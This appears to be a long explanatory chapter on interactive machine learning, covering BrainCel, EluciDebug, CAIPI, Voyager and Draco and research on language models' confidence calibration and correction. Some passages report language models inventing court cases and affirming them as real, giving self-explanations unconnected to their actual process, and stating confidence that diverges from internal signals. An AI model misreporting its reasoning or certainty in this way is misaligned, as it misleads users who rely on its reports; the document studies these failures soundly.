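Comparisons like this one face what Boukhelifa and colleagues call the attribution problem. When one whole system does better than another, it is hard to say which part was responsible. In this study it could have been the coloured rows, the reordering or the decision tree. The thesis was also motivated by ill-defined problems, but the study measured how well analysts found patterns that Sarkar had planted.

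### BrainCel: predicting missing cells

BrainCel is meant for larger and messier spreadsheets than Teach and Try is, so the user can't check every row. The user selects rows they trust and presses Learn, then selects empty cells and presses Guess. The software fills each empty cell using *k*-nearest neighbours. It finds the *k* taught rows most similar to the cell's row and looks at their values in the cell's column. If the column contains numbers, it enters the average of those values, and otherwise the most common one. If a guess is wrong, the user can correct it, teach the corrected row and guess again.

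To help users judge the model, BrainCel has several displays based on what Sarkar calls metamodels. A metamodel gives information about a model without showing its parameters. He proposes three: confidence, or the model's certainty about an output; prediction path, or how it reached that output; and command, or how well it covers the domain.

BrainCel calculates confidence from distance. If $\bar d(r)$ is the average distance from row *r* to its *k* nearest taught rows, then

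$$\text{confidence}(r) = 1 - \frac{\bar d(r)}{\max_s \bar d(s)}$$

where the maximum is over all rows *s* in the spreadsheet. The most isolated row gets 0, and a row identical to its neighbours gets 1.

Suppose the teacher has taught BrainCel four students' results: scores of 50, 72 and 74, which each earned a B, and 90, which earned an A. Let *k* be 2, and let distance be the difference in score. A student with 76 is 2 and 4 points from the two nearest taught rows, an average distance of 3. The most isolated student, with 31, is 19 and 41 points from the two nearest, an average of 30. The confidence for the student with 76 is therefore 1 − 3/30, or 0.9. BrainCel guesses a B because both neighbours have a B, but the correct grade is an A.

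The measure shows how close the taught rows are, not how likely the guess is to be right. It doesn't depend on whether the neighbours agree with each other, but it does depend on unrelated rows. If someone mistypes another student's score of 38 as 382, that row becomes the most isolated, with an average distance of 300. The confidence for the student with 31 then jumps from 0 to 0.9, though the model has learned nothing and its guess, a B, is still wrong. BrainCel colours rows from red for low confidence to pale green for high confidence, so this typing error would turn almost the whole sheet green.

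For the prediction path, BrainCel draws a network that links each row to the taught rows behind its guesses. Sarkar's example of why this matters is a system from the 1990s that predicted whether patients would die of pneumonia. It had learned that patients with asthma were more likely to survive. This was true of its training data, but only because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. Someone who saw only an accurate, confident prediction would have had no reason to object, while a doctor who saw that asthma had lowered the estimated risk would have known something was wrong. (EluciDebug, an email classifier, also lets users correct the model through such explanations.)

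Sarkar explains command with a classifier that separates red points from blue ones by drawing a boundary between them. Its confidence increases with distance from the boundary, so it predicts blue with high confidence in a far corner of the plot, even though there are no training points there. A map of the training points would show this gap. Because everything in that corner is far from any taught row, BrainCel's confidence measure would also show the gap, and in that respect it measures command as much as confidence.

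BrainCel's display of command uses charts to compare the taught rows with the whole spreadsheet, one column at a time. In one of Sarkar's examples, the charts show that the user has taught too few irises of one species. They can fail to show that a combination of values is missing from the taught rows if each value is common on its own. They also can't show whether the spreadsheet is representative of anything outside it.

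### What the BrainCel study found

*Interactive visual machine learning in spreadsheets* (Sarkar, Jamnik and colleagues, 2015) reports a study of BrainCel with seven people from humanities departments at Cambridge, none of whom had studied statistics or machine learning. Each participant filled in missing cells in two spreadsheets, one about irises and one about zoo animals. They used a plain version of BrainCel first, then the version with all the displays, and talked aloud as they worked. The researchers coded the transcripts for moments when participants got stuck.

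With the displays, participants had less trouble choosing tools and making them work together, but they were more often unsure what to aim for, how to use a tool or why the result had surprised them. Sarkar and colleagues attribute this to participants asking harder questions. One participant, who had asked why a row was misclassified when working with the plain version, asked with the displays, "It's gotten that correct, but why is it still not confident about it?"

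That is a better question, about the model rather than a single error. But everyone used the plain version first, so practice may explain the change. The interpretation is also hard to test, because fewer problems would also have counted in favour of the displays. All seven participants filled in both spreadsheets correctly, so there is no evidence that the displays made their results more accurate. The researchers describe the study as exploratory and make no statistical comparison.

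Participants often switched between the spreadsheet and the network to find out why a guess was wrong. They strongly preferred adding training rows to removing them, even though removing a bad row can also improve a model. Sarkar suggests that the word "learning" may partly explain this, because people don't expect anyone to learn by losing knowledge.

### Can language models report their own confidence?

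BrainCel's users chose the training data and could look at it again. People who use a commercial language model can't do this, and they usually can't see its internal calculations. The simplest way for them to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. As with LookOut's *p*, this number is most useful if it is calibrated.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but their answers were right 79% of the time on average. They were overconfident on hard questions, such as logic puzzles from a law school admission test, and underconfident on easier ones about science or a reading passage.

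The researchers also wrote a test with questions whose difficulty they could calculate. A model is given a person's sex and minimum age, predicts the person's age at death, and estimates the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability. For the one-year margin, the models' average estimate was 34.2%, but the true figure was 9.6%.

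The study also measures how much overconfidence grows as the questions get harder. A value of 1 means roughly that a model's stated confidence stays the same however hard the question is, and 0 means that it falls as much as it should. Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, got 0.996. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, averaged 0.168, compared with 0.732 for the six chat models. So at least on this test, some models do express less confidence when a question is hard.

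ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 newer models 200 private multiple-choice questions. They scored the answers with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). Lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. Guessing at random and always saying 25% would score 0.1875, and five models did worse than that.

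The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so a poor score doesn't by itself show poor calibration. A model that is right 70% of the time and always gives 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, which is also worse than random guessing. But a calibrated model has an expected score of at most 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, was badly calibrated. It was also one of Google's more recent models in the test, so a newer model doesn't necessarily give better confidence estimates.

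The comparison with people is weak because it rests on one volunteer, who had a minute per question and access to the internet. That person scored 0.105, almost the same as the best models. Both studies tested models that their developers have since replaced, and the better results for larger and reasoning models suggest that current ones may do better. But a designer who wants to show users a model's confidence should measure its calibration for that model and task.

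### Finding a better signal inside the model

A model may contain better information about its accuracy than it gives the user. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of how likely they are to be right, but that this signal is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. The researchers greatly reduced the calibration error by reading the internal signal and steering the stated confidence to match it.

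Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced inflated confidence in two models to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, and improved calibration by intervening on them while the model was running. Changing how a model is trained can also help. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reasoning models state such a narrow range of confidences that reinforcement learning has little variety to work with. Teaching a model to use a wider range before reinforcement learning, with targets based on its own sampled answers, improved calibration on 16 benchmarks.

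An internal signal is closer to Sarkar's idea of a metamodel than a model's stated confidence is, because a separate layer reads the signal from the model. But only someone with access to the model's internals can build that layer. For commercial models, that is normally the developer, so users depend on the developer to warn them about its own product.

### Why a model's explanation is not a prediction path

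People can also easily ask a language model how it reached an answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that the model produces its reply the same way it produced the answer, by predicting one piece of text after another, without examining the training data or calculations behind the answer. He concludes that the reply isn't an explanation in the sense that matters here, and calls such replies "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

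His example is the New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and had treated its answer of "yes" as independent evidence that the case existed.

Sarkar says that an accurate self-explanation is impossible in theory if the model has no access to information about how it made the prediction. Current models probably don't meet that condition, because they can draw on some of their earlier internal calculations as they write. The work on internal confidence also suggests that a model can contain useful information about its own accuracy. But the same work supports Sarkar's practical warning, since the models' stated confidence didn't match that information.

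This position is stricter than the one in his thesis, where he suggested that a system could explain a neural network as if it were using nearest neighbours, as long as the substitute stayed close to the real model's behaviour. In 2024 he says that presenting an exoplanation to someone who expects an explanation should count as a dark pattern, a deceptive interface design.

He recommends helping users check the output. If a model generates a spreadsheet formula, explaining what the formula does is more useful than explaining how the model produced it. Links to web sources also help, because users can read the sources themselves. Command is harder to provide because, although a language model's output can state that it lacks knowledge of a subject, users have nothing like BrainCel's charts to check that statement against.

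### AI that challenges its user

Sarkar still sees a use for exoplanations, as arguments for the user to consider. In *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*, Sarkar (2024) proposes that AI should sometimes act as a "provocateur" that questions its user's thinking. The essay begins with a history professor whose course questions the usual story of great men. The professor asks an AI how to evaluate Thomas Jefferson's legacy and gets a summary of the general consensus. A confidence score wouldn't help, because the problem isn't a factual error.

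*When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* (2024) applies the idea to spreadsheets. It uses a distinction from Sarkar's thesis between knowing how to operate the software, knowing which analysis is appropriate, and knowing what the data mean. A shop owner who understands the sales figures perfectly may still not notice that a suggested method is unsuitable. A short critique could point this out.

Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *It makes you think*, tested such critiques, which they call provocations, with 24 people who were using AI to draw up shortlists. The software suggested criteria for ranking the candidates. For some participants, each criterion came with a critique of up to two sentences about its risks, limits or biases. For example, it might suggest ranking job applicants by years of experience and warn that this would disadvantage people who had changed careers.

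Drosos and colleagues found that provocations could make participants think more critically about the suggestions and their own reasoning. They also see provocations as a way to counter "mechanised convergence", the tendency of people who use generative AI to produce similar work. But they mainly aimed to understand how people experienced the provocations, so the study is weak evidence that the shortlists improved.

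Users can judge provocations on their merits without knowing how the model produced them, which is an advantage over stated confidence and self-explanations. A manager can decide whether years of experience is a fair criterion even if nothing in particular led the model to generate that critique. But judging a provocation takes time and knowledge, and a manager in a hurry can easily accept the suggestion and ignore the critique. Drosos and colleagues found that the urgency of the task and the user's expertise affected how people experienced provocations.

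## EluciDebug: correcting a model through its explanations

BrainCel linked each guess to the rows behind it, but users could respond only by changing the rows. EluciDebug, a prototype email classifier, also lets users change the reasons behind its guesses. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who wants emails from her colleague Bob to go into her sports folder if they mention hockey and her project folder if they are about work. If she can only label messages, and she files one of Bob's hockey emails under sports, the classifier may treat "Bob" as the reason. Correcting this with labels would take many more emails. It is quicker to tell the classifier that "hockey" matters and "Bob" doesn't.

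When the user selects a message, EluciDebug shows the words that affected its prediction. Each word's colour shows which folder it supports, and its size shows how strongly. A bar chart shows how many messages each folder contains, which also affects the prediction. Another panel lists every word the classifier uses, with one bar per folder. The user can add or remove words, or drag a bar up or down.

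### How dragging a word changes the classifier

EluciDebug uses a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word as separate evidence, as Graham's spam filter does. The probability that message *d* belongs in folder *c* is proportional to

$$\Pr(c)\prod_n \Pr(w_n \mid c)^{f_n}$$

where Pr(*c*) is the folder's share of the training messages and *f<sub>n</sub>* is the number of times word *w<sub>n</sub>* appears in *d*. The classifier estimates each word's probability from the folder's training messages:

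$$\Pr(w_n \mid c) = \frac{p_{nc} + F_{nc}}{\sum_x (p_{xc} + F_{xc})}$$

Here *F<sub>nc</sub>* is how often the word has appeared in the folder. The smoothing term *p<sub>nc</sub>*, normally 1, adds imaginary appearances so that a word new to the folder doesn't make the whole product zero. When the user drags a word's bar up, EluciDebug increases *p<sub>nc</sub>*.

Suppose Alice has filed equal numbers of messages under hockey and baseball, and the classifier uses five words, which have appeared this often:

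| Word | Hockey | Baseball |
|---|---|---|
| ice | 6 | 0 |
| playoffs | 1 | 1 |
| team | 6 | 5 |
| season | 2 | 4 |
| pitcher | 0 | 5 |

Each folder has 15 real appearances and 5 imaginary ones, so "playoffs" has a probability of 2/20, or 0.10, in both. "Season" has 0.15 in hockey and 0.25 in baseball. A new message about hockey contains "playoffs" and "season" once each. Multiplying the two words' probabilities gives 0.015 for hockey and 0.025 for baseball. Hockey therefore has a probability of 0.38, so the classifier wrongly chooses baseball.

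Alice drags the hockey bar for "playoffs" up until its smoothing term is 6. The hockey total rises to 25, so "playoffs" now has a probability of 7/25, or 0.28, and "season" has 3/25, or 0.12. The hockey product becomes 0.0336, and the message moves to the hockey folder. Two other messages also move:

| Message | Correct folder | Probability of hockey before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "playoffs", "season" | Hockey | 0.38 | 0.57 |
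| "playoffs" twice, "pitcher" | Baseball | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| "team" | Hockey | 0.54 | 0.48 |

Alice has corrected one message, but two others are now in the wrong folder. The last one moves even though it doesn't contain "playoffs", because the probabilities of all the words in a folder add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others.

EluciDebug therefore shows the effects of every change. It puts a grey background behind messages whose predicted folder has just changed, and marks rises and falls in confidence with arrows. Users can undo as many changes to the word list as they like. As Alice labels more messages, the real counts grow, which would make her imaginary appearances matter less. EluciDebug prevents this by recalculating the smoothing terms to keep their proportion to the real counts constant.

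### Correcting words or labelling messages

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. Each had 30 minutes to train a classifier to separate hockey messages from baseball messages, starting with five labelled examples of each and 1,185 unlabelled messages. Forty people used the full program. The other 37 used a version without explanations or word controls, so they could only label messages.

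The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the messages a classifier puts in a folder belong there with how many of the folder's messages it finds. The averages were:

| | Labels only | Full program |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| F1 during the task | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 after retraining on all words | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding of the classifier (out of 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |

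People with the full program each added about 34 words and removed 7 of the classifier's original 10. During the task, they got better classifiers with fewer actions than the label-only group, and each action improved the F1 score about twice as much. But the program limited the label-only classifiers to the ten most informative words, to match the short list it showed the other group. When the researchers retrained every classifier on all the words in its labelled messages, the label-only group's classifiers did better. That group had labelled almost four times as many messages in the same half hour. So correcting words is a good option for someone like Alice, who has few messages to label, but someone with a thousand may do better by only labelling.

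The result on understanding is also weaker than it looks. Participants had to explain how a classifier would sort 12 short messages, and those from the full-program group had a list of its important words in front of them. Most of their advantage came from noticing words with no obvious link to the topic, which they could have read off the list. They scored 6.8 out of 8 on this, against 2.8 for the other group. Few people in either group understood that folder size mattered, even though the full program showed it in a chart.

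### Right for the wrong reason

EluciDebug depends on a classifier with a short list of readable words. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, present a method called CAIPI that works with almost any classifier, because it changes the training data instead of the model's weights. It repeats these steps:

1. Train the model on the labelled examples.
2. Choose an unlabelled example, typically one the model is unsure about.
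3. Predict its label and explain the prediction. CAIPI uses LIME, a program that alters parts of the input, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the results. This identifies the parts that mattered most.
4. Show the user the example, the prediction and the explanation. If both are right, the user does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, the user gives the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the user marks the parts that shouldn't have mattered.
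5. For each marked part, make several copies of the example with that part changed and the label kept.
6. Add the example and the copies to the training data, and start again.

Suppose a model recognises a shirt correctly, but only because of a grey square in the corner of the picture. The user marks the square, and CAIPI adds copies of the picture, all labelled "shirt", in which the square has random shades. The shade is now a less reliable clue, so the model has to use something else.

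In the main experiment, the researchers added a small square to a corner of each picture in a dataset of 70,000 clothing pictures. The shade of the square depended on the type of clothing in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without corrections, a neural network got 97.8% of the training pictures right but only 48.2% of the test pictures. With one altered copy per training picture, its test accuracy was 82.1%, and with five it was 85.8%. Training accuracy fell to 92.4%, so the corrections would have seemed harmful to anyone who looked only at that figure.

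Software simulated the corrections in this experiment by adding copies for every training picture, as if a user had found every misleading square. The results show that corrections of this kind can work, but not how many a person would have to make or how often that person would be mistaken.

A smaller test in the preprint *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) shows more clearly what reasons add to labels. Every training picture fits both of two colour rules or neither, so labels alone couldn't show which rule the teacher has in mind. Simulated corrections pushed one type of classifier towards the intended rule but had little effect on another type, which wasn't suited to rules that depend on only a few pixels. So a correction can also fail because the model can't easily learn what the user means.

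*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020) describes another way to use the same feedback, which is to penalise a neural network during training whenever it relies on parts of the input that the user has marked as irrelevant. According to TU Darmstadt's *Trust in AI but not blindly*, correcting a model that detects plant disease slightly lowered its detection rate, but its predictions then had the right basis. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022), a survey of such methods, concludes that no general method yet meets all of EluciDebug's principles, which include giving faithful explanations, not overwhelming users and always honouring their feedback.

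### Correcting a system can reduce trust in it

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, expected people to trust a system more if they could correct it, at least when the system improved. They showed 153 people 90 photographs in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces, though the researchers had prepared the boxes themselves. Some participants had to delete wrong boxes and draw missing ones, and were told that the system would learn from these corrections between rounds. The others only said whether each picture was right. Everyone saw 18 pictures with errors. For some people accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over three rounds, while for others it fell or stayed at 80%.

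Participants who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it improved. The effects were small, with corrections accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust and 3.5% of the variation in perceived accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing an error takes more effort than approving a correct picture, so people remember the errors better. Participants may also have found correcting a nuisance, and those who made corrections had to wait 45 seconds between rounds. The experiment can't separate these possible causes.

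Lower trust is harmful only if it makes people reject a system they should use. Someone who remembers a system's errors may be less prone to automation bias. More worryingly, participants who saw accuracy rise were more likely than those who saw it stay the same to agree that the system used their corrections properly, even though it had used none of them. People may therefore believe they control a system because it happens to improve while they are correcting it.

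As remedies, Honeycutt and colleagues propose that systems learn from people's ordinary behaviour (as LookOut did), warn users who spend a disproportionate amount of time on errors, and explain their predictions. A little evidence supports explanations. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students the same series of predictions with different explanations. Without explanations, 35% believed that the model had learned the correct rule. This rose to 65% when the explanations came to match the rule and fell to 12% when they didn't. But these students only watched, so the study doesn't show whether explanations would offset the effect of making corrections.

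### Users who repeat what the model told them

EluciDebug's bars start at the classifier's estimates. A user who isn't sure about a word may be guided by the estimate and submit it as their own opinion. The model then counts the same training data twice and becomes too confident in patterns that may be noise. Any system that shows people its training data or its estimates before asking for feedback has this risk, including one with displays like BrainCel's.

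*User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect with a model that predicts star ratings from the text of kitchen product reviews. The model had only 500 training reviews, so human knowledge was likely to help. Participants used sliders to rate how likely each of 70 words was to be relevant. The sliders started at zero for 23 people and at the model's estimates for 22.

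The proposed remedy is to work out what the user knew before seeing the estimate. It assumes that people combine their own knowledge with the model's estimate as Bayes' rule prescribes. If the model shows *m* and the user answers *u*, then the user's own evidence *A* satisfies

$$\frac{A}{1-A} = \frac{u/(1-u)}{m/(1-m)}$$

where 0.5 means no evidence either way. For the word "best", the model showed 0.89 and the average answer was 0.90. That gives an *A* of only 0.53, because the answer adds almost nothing to the estimate. For "recommend", the model showed 0.16 and people answered 0.74 on average, which gives 0.94. They knew something that the model had missed.

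The model's average squared error on new reviews was 1.835 without feedback. Using the answers of people who had seen its estimates reduced the error to 1.744, and removing the estimates' influence from those answers reduced it further, to 1.705. The feedback therefore helped despite the repetition, but less than it could have. Removing the estimates' influence improved the results of all 22 people.

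The formula can still give the wrong result for individual answers. For "disappointed", the model showed 0.99 and people answered 0.96 on average. This gives an *A* of 0.20, which counts as evidence that the word is irrelevant, though anyone who answers 0.96 clearly believes it is relevant. Ten of the 22 people said they hadn't paid much attention to the estimates, so the assumption behind the formula is doubtful for them. A simpler precaution would be to ask people for their opinions before showing them the estimate, but then they couldn't use it to decide which words need attention.

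### Corrections without readable weights

A neural network usually has no single number for "playoffs" that a user could drag. It turns each input into a long list of numbers, which is the input's position in a "latent space" where inputs that the network treats as similar are close together. The tool in *Human in the Latent Loop (HILL)* (Geissler, Krupp and colleagues, 2025) lets users rearrange this space. It pauses training and shows the examples as coloured dots on a flat map. The user can drag single dots or whole classes, for example to move aeroplanes away from birds. Training then continues, giving equal weight to classifying the examples correctly and matching the spacing of the user's arrangement.

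Fourteen people used the tool on a set of small photographs and a set of movement-sensor readings. The best results were 1.6 and 2.2 percentage points more accurate than ordinary training, and even the worst were better. Geissler and colleagues see this as evidence that human intuition helps.

But the participants used contradictory strategies. Some pushed similar classes apart, others moved them together, and one person deliberately tried the opposite of an earlier approach. If nearly any arrangement helps, the benefit may come from the extra pressure to form tidy clusters rather than from people's knowledge of birds. A comparison with arrangements made by a simple program would have tested this. Participants also saw the validation accuracy after each round and could adjust to it, which is another form of the double counting that Daee and colleagues describe.

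Dragging a dot also gives the network no reason for the move. In *Talking Back*, Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025) propose that people give AI systems reasons directly. One of their examples builds on an existing system that asks "are you sure?" when a user's label seems to contradict an earlier one. The user could answer that the two cases differ because some property is much larger in the new one. This would let the user point out something that should matter, which isn't possible in CAIPI, where users can only mark what shouldn't.

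Knowing how far a reason applies is harder. Someone may choose one job candidate for a PhD and a strong publication record, then choose the next for industrial experience. Both reasons can be sound, but a model that treated either as a general rule would reject good candidates. Dix and colleagues suggest ways to build such reasons into decision trees and neural networks, but they report no experiments. They also ask who benefits if, say, a hospital's staff spend months explaining their decisions to a system that a technology company owns.

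### Telling a language model that it is wrong

Users of language models can already explain their corrections in their own words. A correction normally doesn't change the model's weights, but it becomes part of the conversation, and the model may or may not use it in its next reply.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how much a correction adds. They planted errors in good answers, such as removing the condition from a database command so that it deletes every user instead of only the inactive ones. They then asked models to improve the answers with and without feedback, and did the same with complaints from real conversations. The models fixed this share of the problems:

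| | Planted errors, no feedback | Planted errors, feedback | Real complaints, no feedback | Real complaints, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (small) | 42.7% | 77.9% | 26% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (larger) | 86.3% | 95.6% | 70% | 89% |

The larger model found more errors by itself, so the user's help made less difference, though it still added 19 points on real complaints. The figures for real complaints are less certain because the automated check for whether a problem was fixed agreed poorly with human annotators on those conversations.

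Developers may also underestimate such feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the real complaints that the larger model had resolved only with feedback, and asked another model which of the two answers was better. It chose the corrected answer 34% of the time. A company relying on such a judge could conclude that its users' corrections were worthless.

Even when a model accepts a correction, traces of the mistake can remain. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants help with a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting. The user explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a launch failed, and the assistant adds the causes but keeps the upbeat tone meant for the board. In the paper's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 54.2% of tasks when it had all the information at once, but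 in 42.8% when it got an ambiguous request first and the clarification later. Traces of the wrong interpretation were most common in code, where an early assumption can shape everything built on it. The same model judged the answers, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

Long conversations make this worse. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) reports that as a dialogue went on, models kept their correct answers but used less of the new feedback and were less able to infer what else it implied. They did better when the user edited the mistaken answer directly instead of sending another message. Such editing is close to Shneiderman's direct manipulation, with the model's text as the visible object.

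The model's own earlier replies seem to be part of the problem. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested models that answer questions about videos while receiving new clues. When a clue ruled out their previous answer, 14 open models repeated it 29% to 65% of the time, and four frontier models did so 15% to 29% of the time. On three models, deleting or hiding the earlier replies gave about the same accuracy as having the user point out each mistake, without requiring the user to know which replies were wrong.

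Another remedy is to return to the short training cycle of interactive machine learning. *Test-Time Policy Adaptation for Enhanced Multi-Turn Interactions with LLMs* (2025) presents a method that updates the model after each failure. Models updated this way kept solving more problems late in a conversation, when models that only received messages had mostly stopped improving. However, the method requires access to the model's weights.

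### When the user is wrong

Kulesza and colleagues wanted systems always to honour feedback. That makes sense for Alice's folders, since she decides what belongs in them. If she disputes the answer to a factual question, though, the model may be right, and this will happen more often as models improve. When challenged, a good model would change its answer only if it was wrong.

*Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) had users challenge models' answers in several ways. On questions that had an answer, the GPT model kept more than 99% of its correct answers, but also 72% to 73% of its wrong ones. Claude kept 98% of its correct answers and 57% to 59% of its wrong ones, but when it changed a wrong answer, it often gave another wrong one. All the models made more mistakes under challenge when they had correctly identified a question as having no answer. In those cases,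 DeepSeek's error rate ranged from 12% to 31%, depending on the type of challenge.

When a model stands by its answer after a challenge, the user learns little. Suppose the GPT model is right 80% of the time and a user challenges every answer. Out of every 100 answers, it would keep about 79 correct ones and 14 wrong ones, so an answer it keeps has about an 85% chance of being right, up from 80%. The user would usually learn more by checking the answer against an independent source.

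## Voyager: choosing charts from automatic recommendations

Voyager, a 2015 tool for exploring data, draws many charts and lets the user decide which ones to examine, keep or follow up. BrainCel and EluciDebug let people change a model, but choices in Voyager don't train anything, because it follows fixed rules. A later system, Draco, can learn some of its rules from data.

### How a chart affects what people notice

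A visual encoding is the assignment of data fields to chart properties such as position, length or colour. Suppose a company has two shops with these sales:

| Shop | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 20 |
| South | 40 | 44 |

The data have three fields, and here are two ways to encode them:

| Field | Line chart | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Year | Horizontal position | Horizontal position |
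| Shop | Colour of the line | Vertical position |
| Sales | Vertical position | Darkness of the square |

The line chart and the heatmap contain the same numbers. In the line chart, North's line is clearly steeper, so readers can see that its sales grew more. In the heatmap, South's squares are much darker than North's, but it is hard to judge which shop grew more. A third chart that left out the shops would show total sales rising from 50 to 64, but not that North accounted for 10 of the extra 14.

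Analysts often have to make these choices before they know the data. In *Voyager*, Wongsuphasawat, Moritz and colleagues (2015) say that analysts should normally look at each variable before studying relationships, but may skip this step because they settle on a question too early or find building the charts tedious. Voyager is meant to help analysts see more of the data first.

### How Voyager chooses charts

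The main example in *Voyager* is a dataset of 406 cars with nine variables. Nine variables can form 511 different combinations, and there are many ways to draw each one. Voyager narrows these down as follows:

1. The user sees a chart of each variable on its own and clicks one of interest, such as horsepower.
2. Voyager's recommendation engine, Compass, forms sets of variables: horsepower alone, and horsepower with each of the other eight. It adds only one variable at a time so that users don't lose their bearings.
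3. For each set, Compass prepares a table of the raw data and a summary table, such as the mean horsepower for each region of origin.
4. Compass lists the possible encodings of each table and discards unsuitable ones. For example, it never uses shape to show a quantity, and a line chart must have a variable on both axes.
5. It scores the remaining charts, mainly by how well people can read each encoding. It then groups near-duplicates, such as the same chart with its axes swapped, and keeps the best in each group.
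6. The gallery shows the best chart for each table. The user can bookmark it, open it to see other encodings, or select another variable and get a new gallery.

Compass uses some statistics about the data, such as how many different values a variable has, but it doesn't measure how interesting each variable is. It puts the user's own selection first, then orders the suggestions by the type and name of the variable each one adds. This makes the gallery predictable, but a strong relationship may be far down the page.

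### Ranking three charts

Suppose the user selects horsepower, miles per gallon and region of origin, which has three values. Three of the possible charts are:

- **A:** a scatter plot of horsepower against miles per gallon, with a colour for each region
- **B:** the same scatter plot split into three panels, one per region
- **C:** horsepower on the horizontal axis and a row for each region, with bigger dots for cars that get more miles per gallon

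Compass adds up weighted scores for features like these. Its designers tuned the weights by hand. The numbers below are invented, but they follow the designers' order of preference:

| Chart | Horsepower | Miles per gallon | Region | Extra screen space | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 2.7 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 2.5 |
| C | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 2.4 |

Chart A goes in the gallery, and the user can open it to find the others. Suppose the user selects manufacturer instead of region, and there are 30 manufacturers. People can't easily tell 30 colours apart, and 30 panels take up too much space, so Compass penalises both. With a penalty of 0.5, A falls to 2.2 and B to 2.0, so C ranks first. But C shows miles per gallon only by dot size, so the colour penalty makes the user less likely to notice that powerful cars use more fuel.

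### Draco: learning the weights

Draco, which Moritz, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Formalizing Visualization Design Knowledge as Constraints* (2018), can learn such weights from data. It has hard constraints, which exclude a chart completely, and soft constraints, which express preferences. One hard constraint, according to *Too Many Cooks* (2023), rules out a logarithmic scale for data that include zero or negative numbers. A chart may break a soft constraint, but at a cost:

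$$\text{cost}(v) = \sum_i w_i\,n_i(v)$$

Here *n<sub>i</sub>*(*v*) is the number of times chart *v* breaks soft constraint *i*, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is that constraint's weight. The user specifies part of a chart, such as the fields it must include, and a solver finds the completion with the lowest cost.

To learn the weights, Draco needs pairs of charts in which one is known to be better. These can come from experiments on how well people read different charts. For each pair, the worse chart should cost more:

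$$\sum_i w_i\,\big(n_i(\text{worse}) - n_i(\text{better})\big) > 0$$

Suppose there are only two soft constraints, one against using colour for categories and one against splitting a chart into panels. Chart A breaks the first and chart B breaks the second. If an experiment finds that people read A more accurately, the weight on panels must be greater than the weight on colour. If a second experiment, with a different task, finds the opposite, no pair of weights can fit both results. Someone would have to add a constraint that takes the task into account.

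Learned weights also depend on what the experiments measured. Zeng, Moh and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation-Focused Framework for Visualization Recommendation Algorithms*, point out that a chart people can read well doesn't necessarily help their analysis. For example, a person might read every value correctly from a chart of the wrong variables.

People still have to write the constraints themselves. Gyarmati, Moritz and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Visualization Design Knowledge for Grounding Generative Reasoning and Situated Feedback*, say that this is difficult and that the results are too rigid for many particular situations. Language models can choose charts without formal rules, but tend to favour popular conventions over practices supported by evidence. (*DracoGPT* (2024) uses Draco's weights to describe language models' preferences.)

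### Recommendations and open exploration

Wongsuphasawat and colleagues compared Voyager with PoleStar, a tool they modelled on Tableau, in which users build each chart by dragging fields onto properties such as the horizontal axis or colour. PoleStar could produce every chart Voyager could suggest. Sixteen students each explored one dataset with one tool and another dataset with the other tool, spending up to 30 minutes on each. One dataset was about films and the other about aircraft hitting wildlife. The researchers asked the students to get a comprehensive sense of the data and bookmark anything worth sharing.

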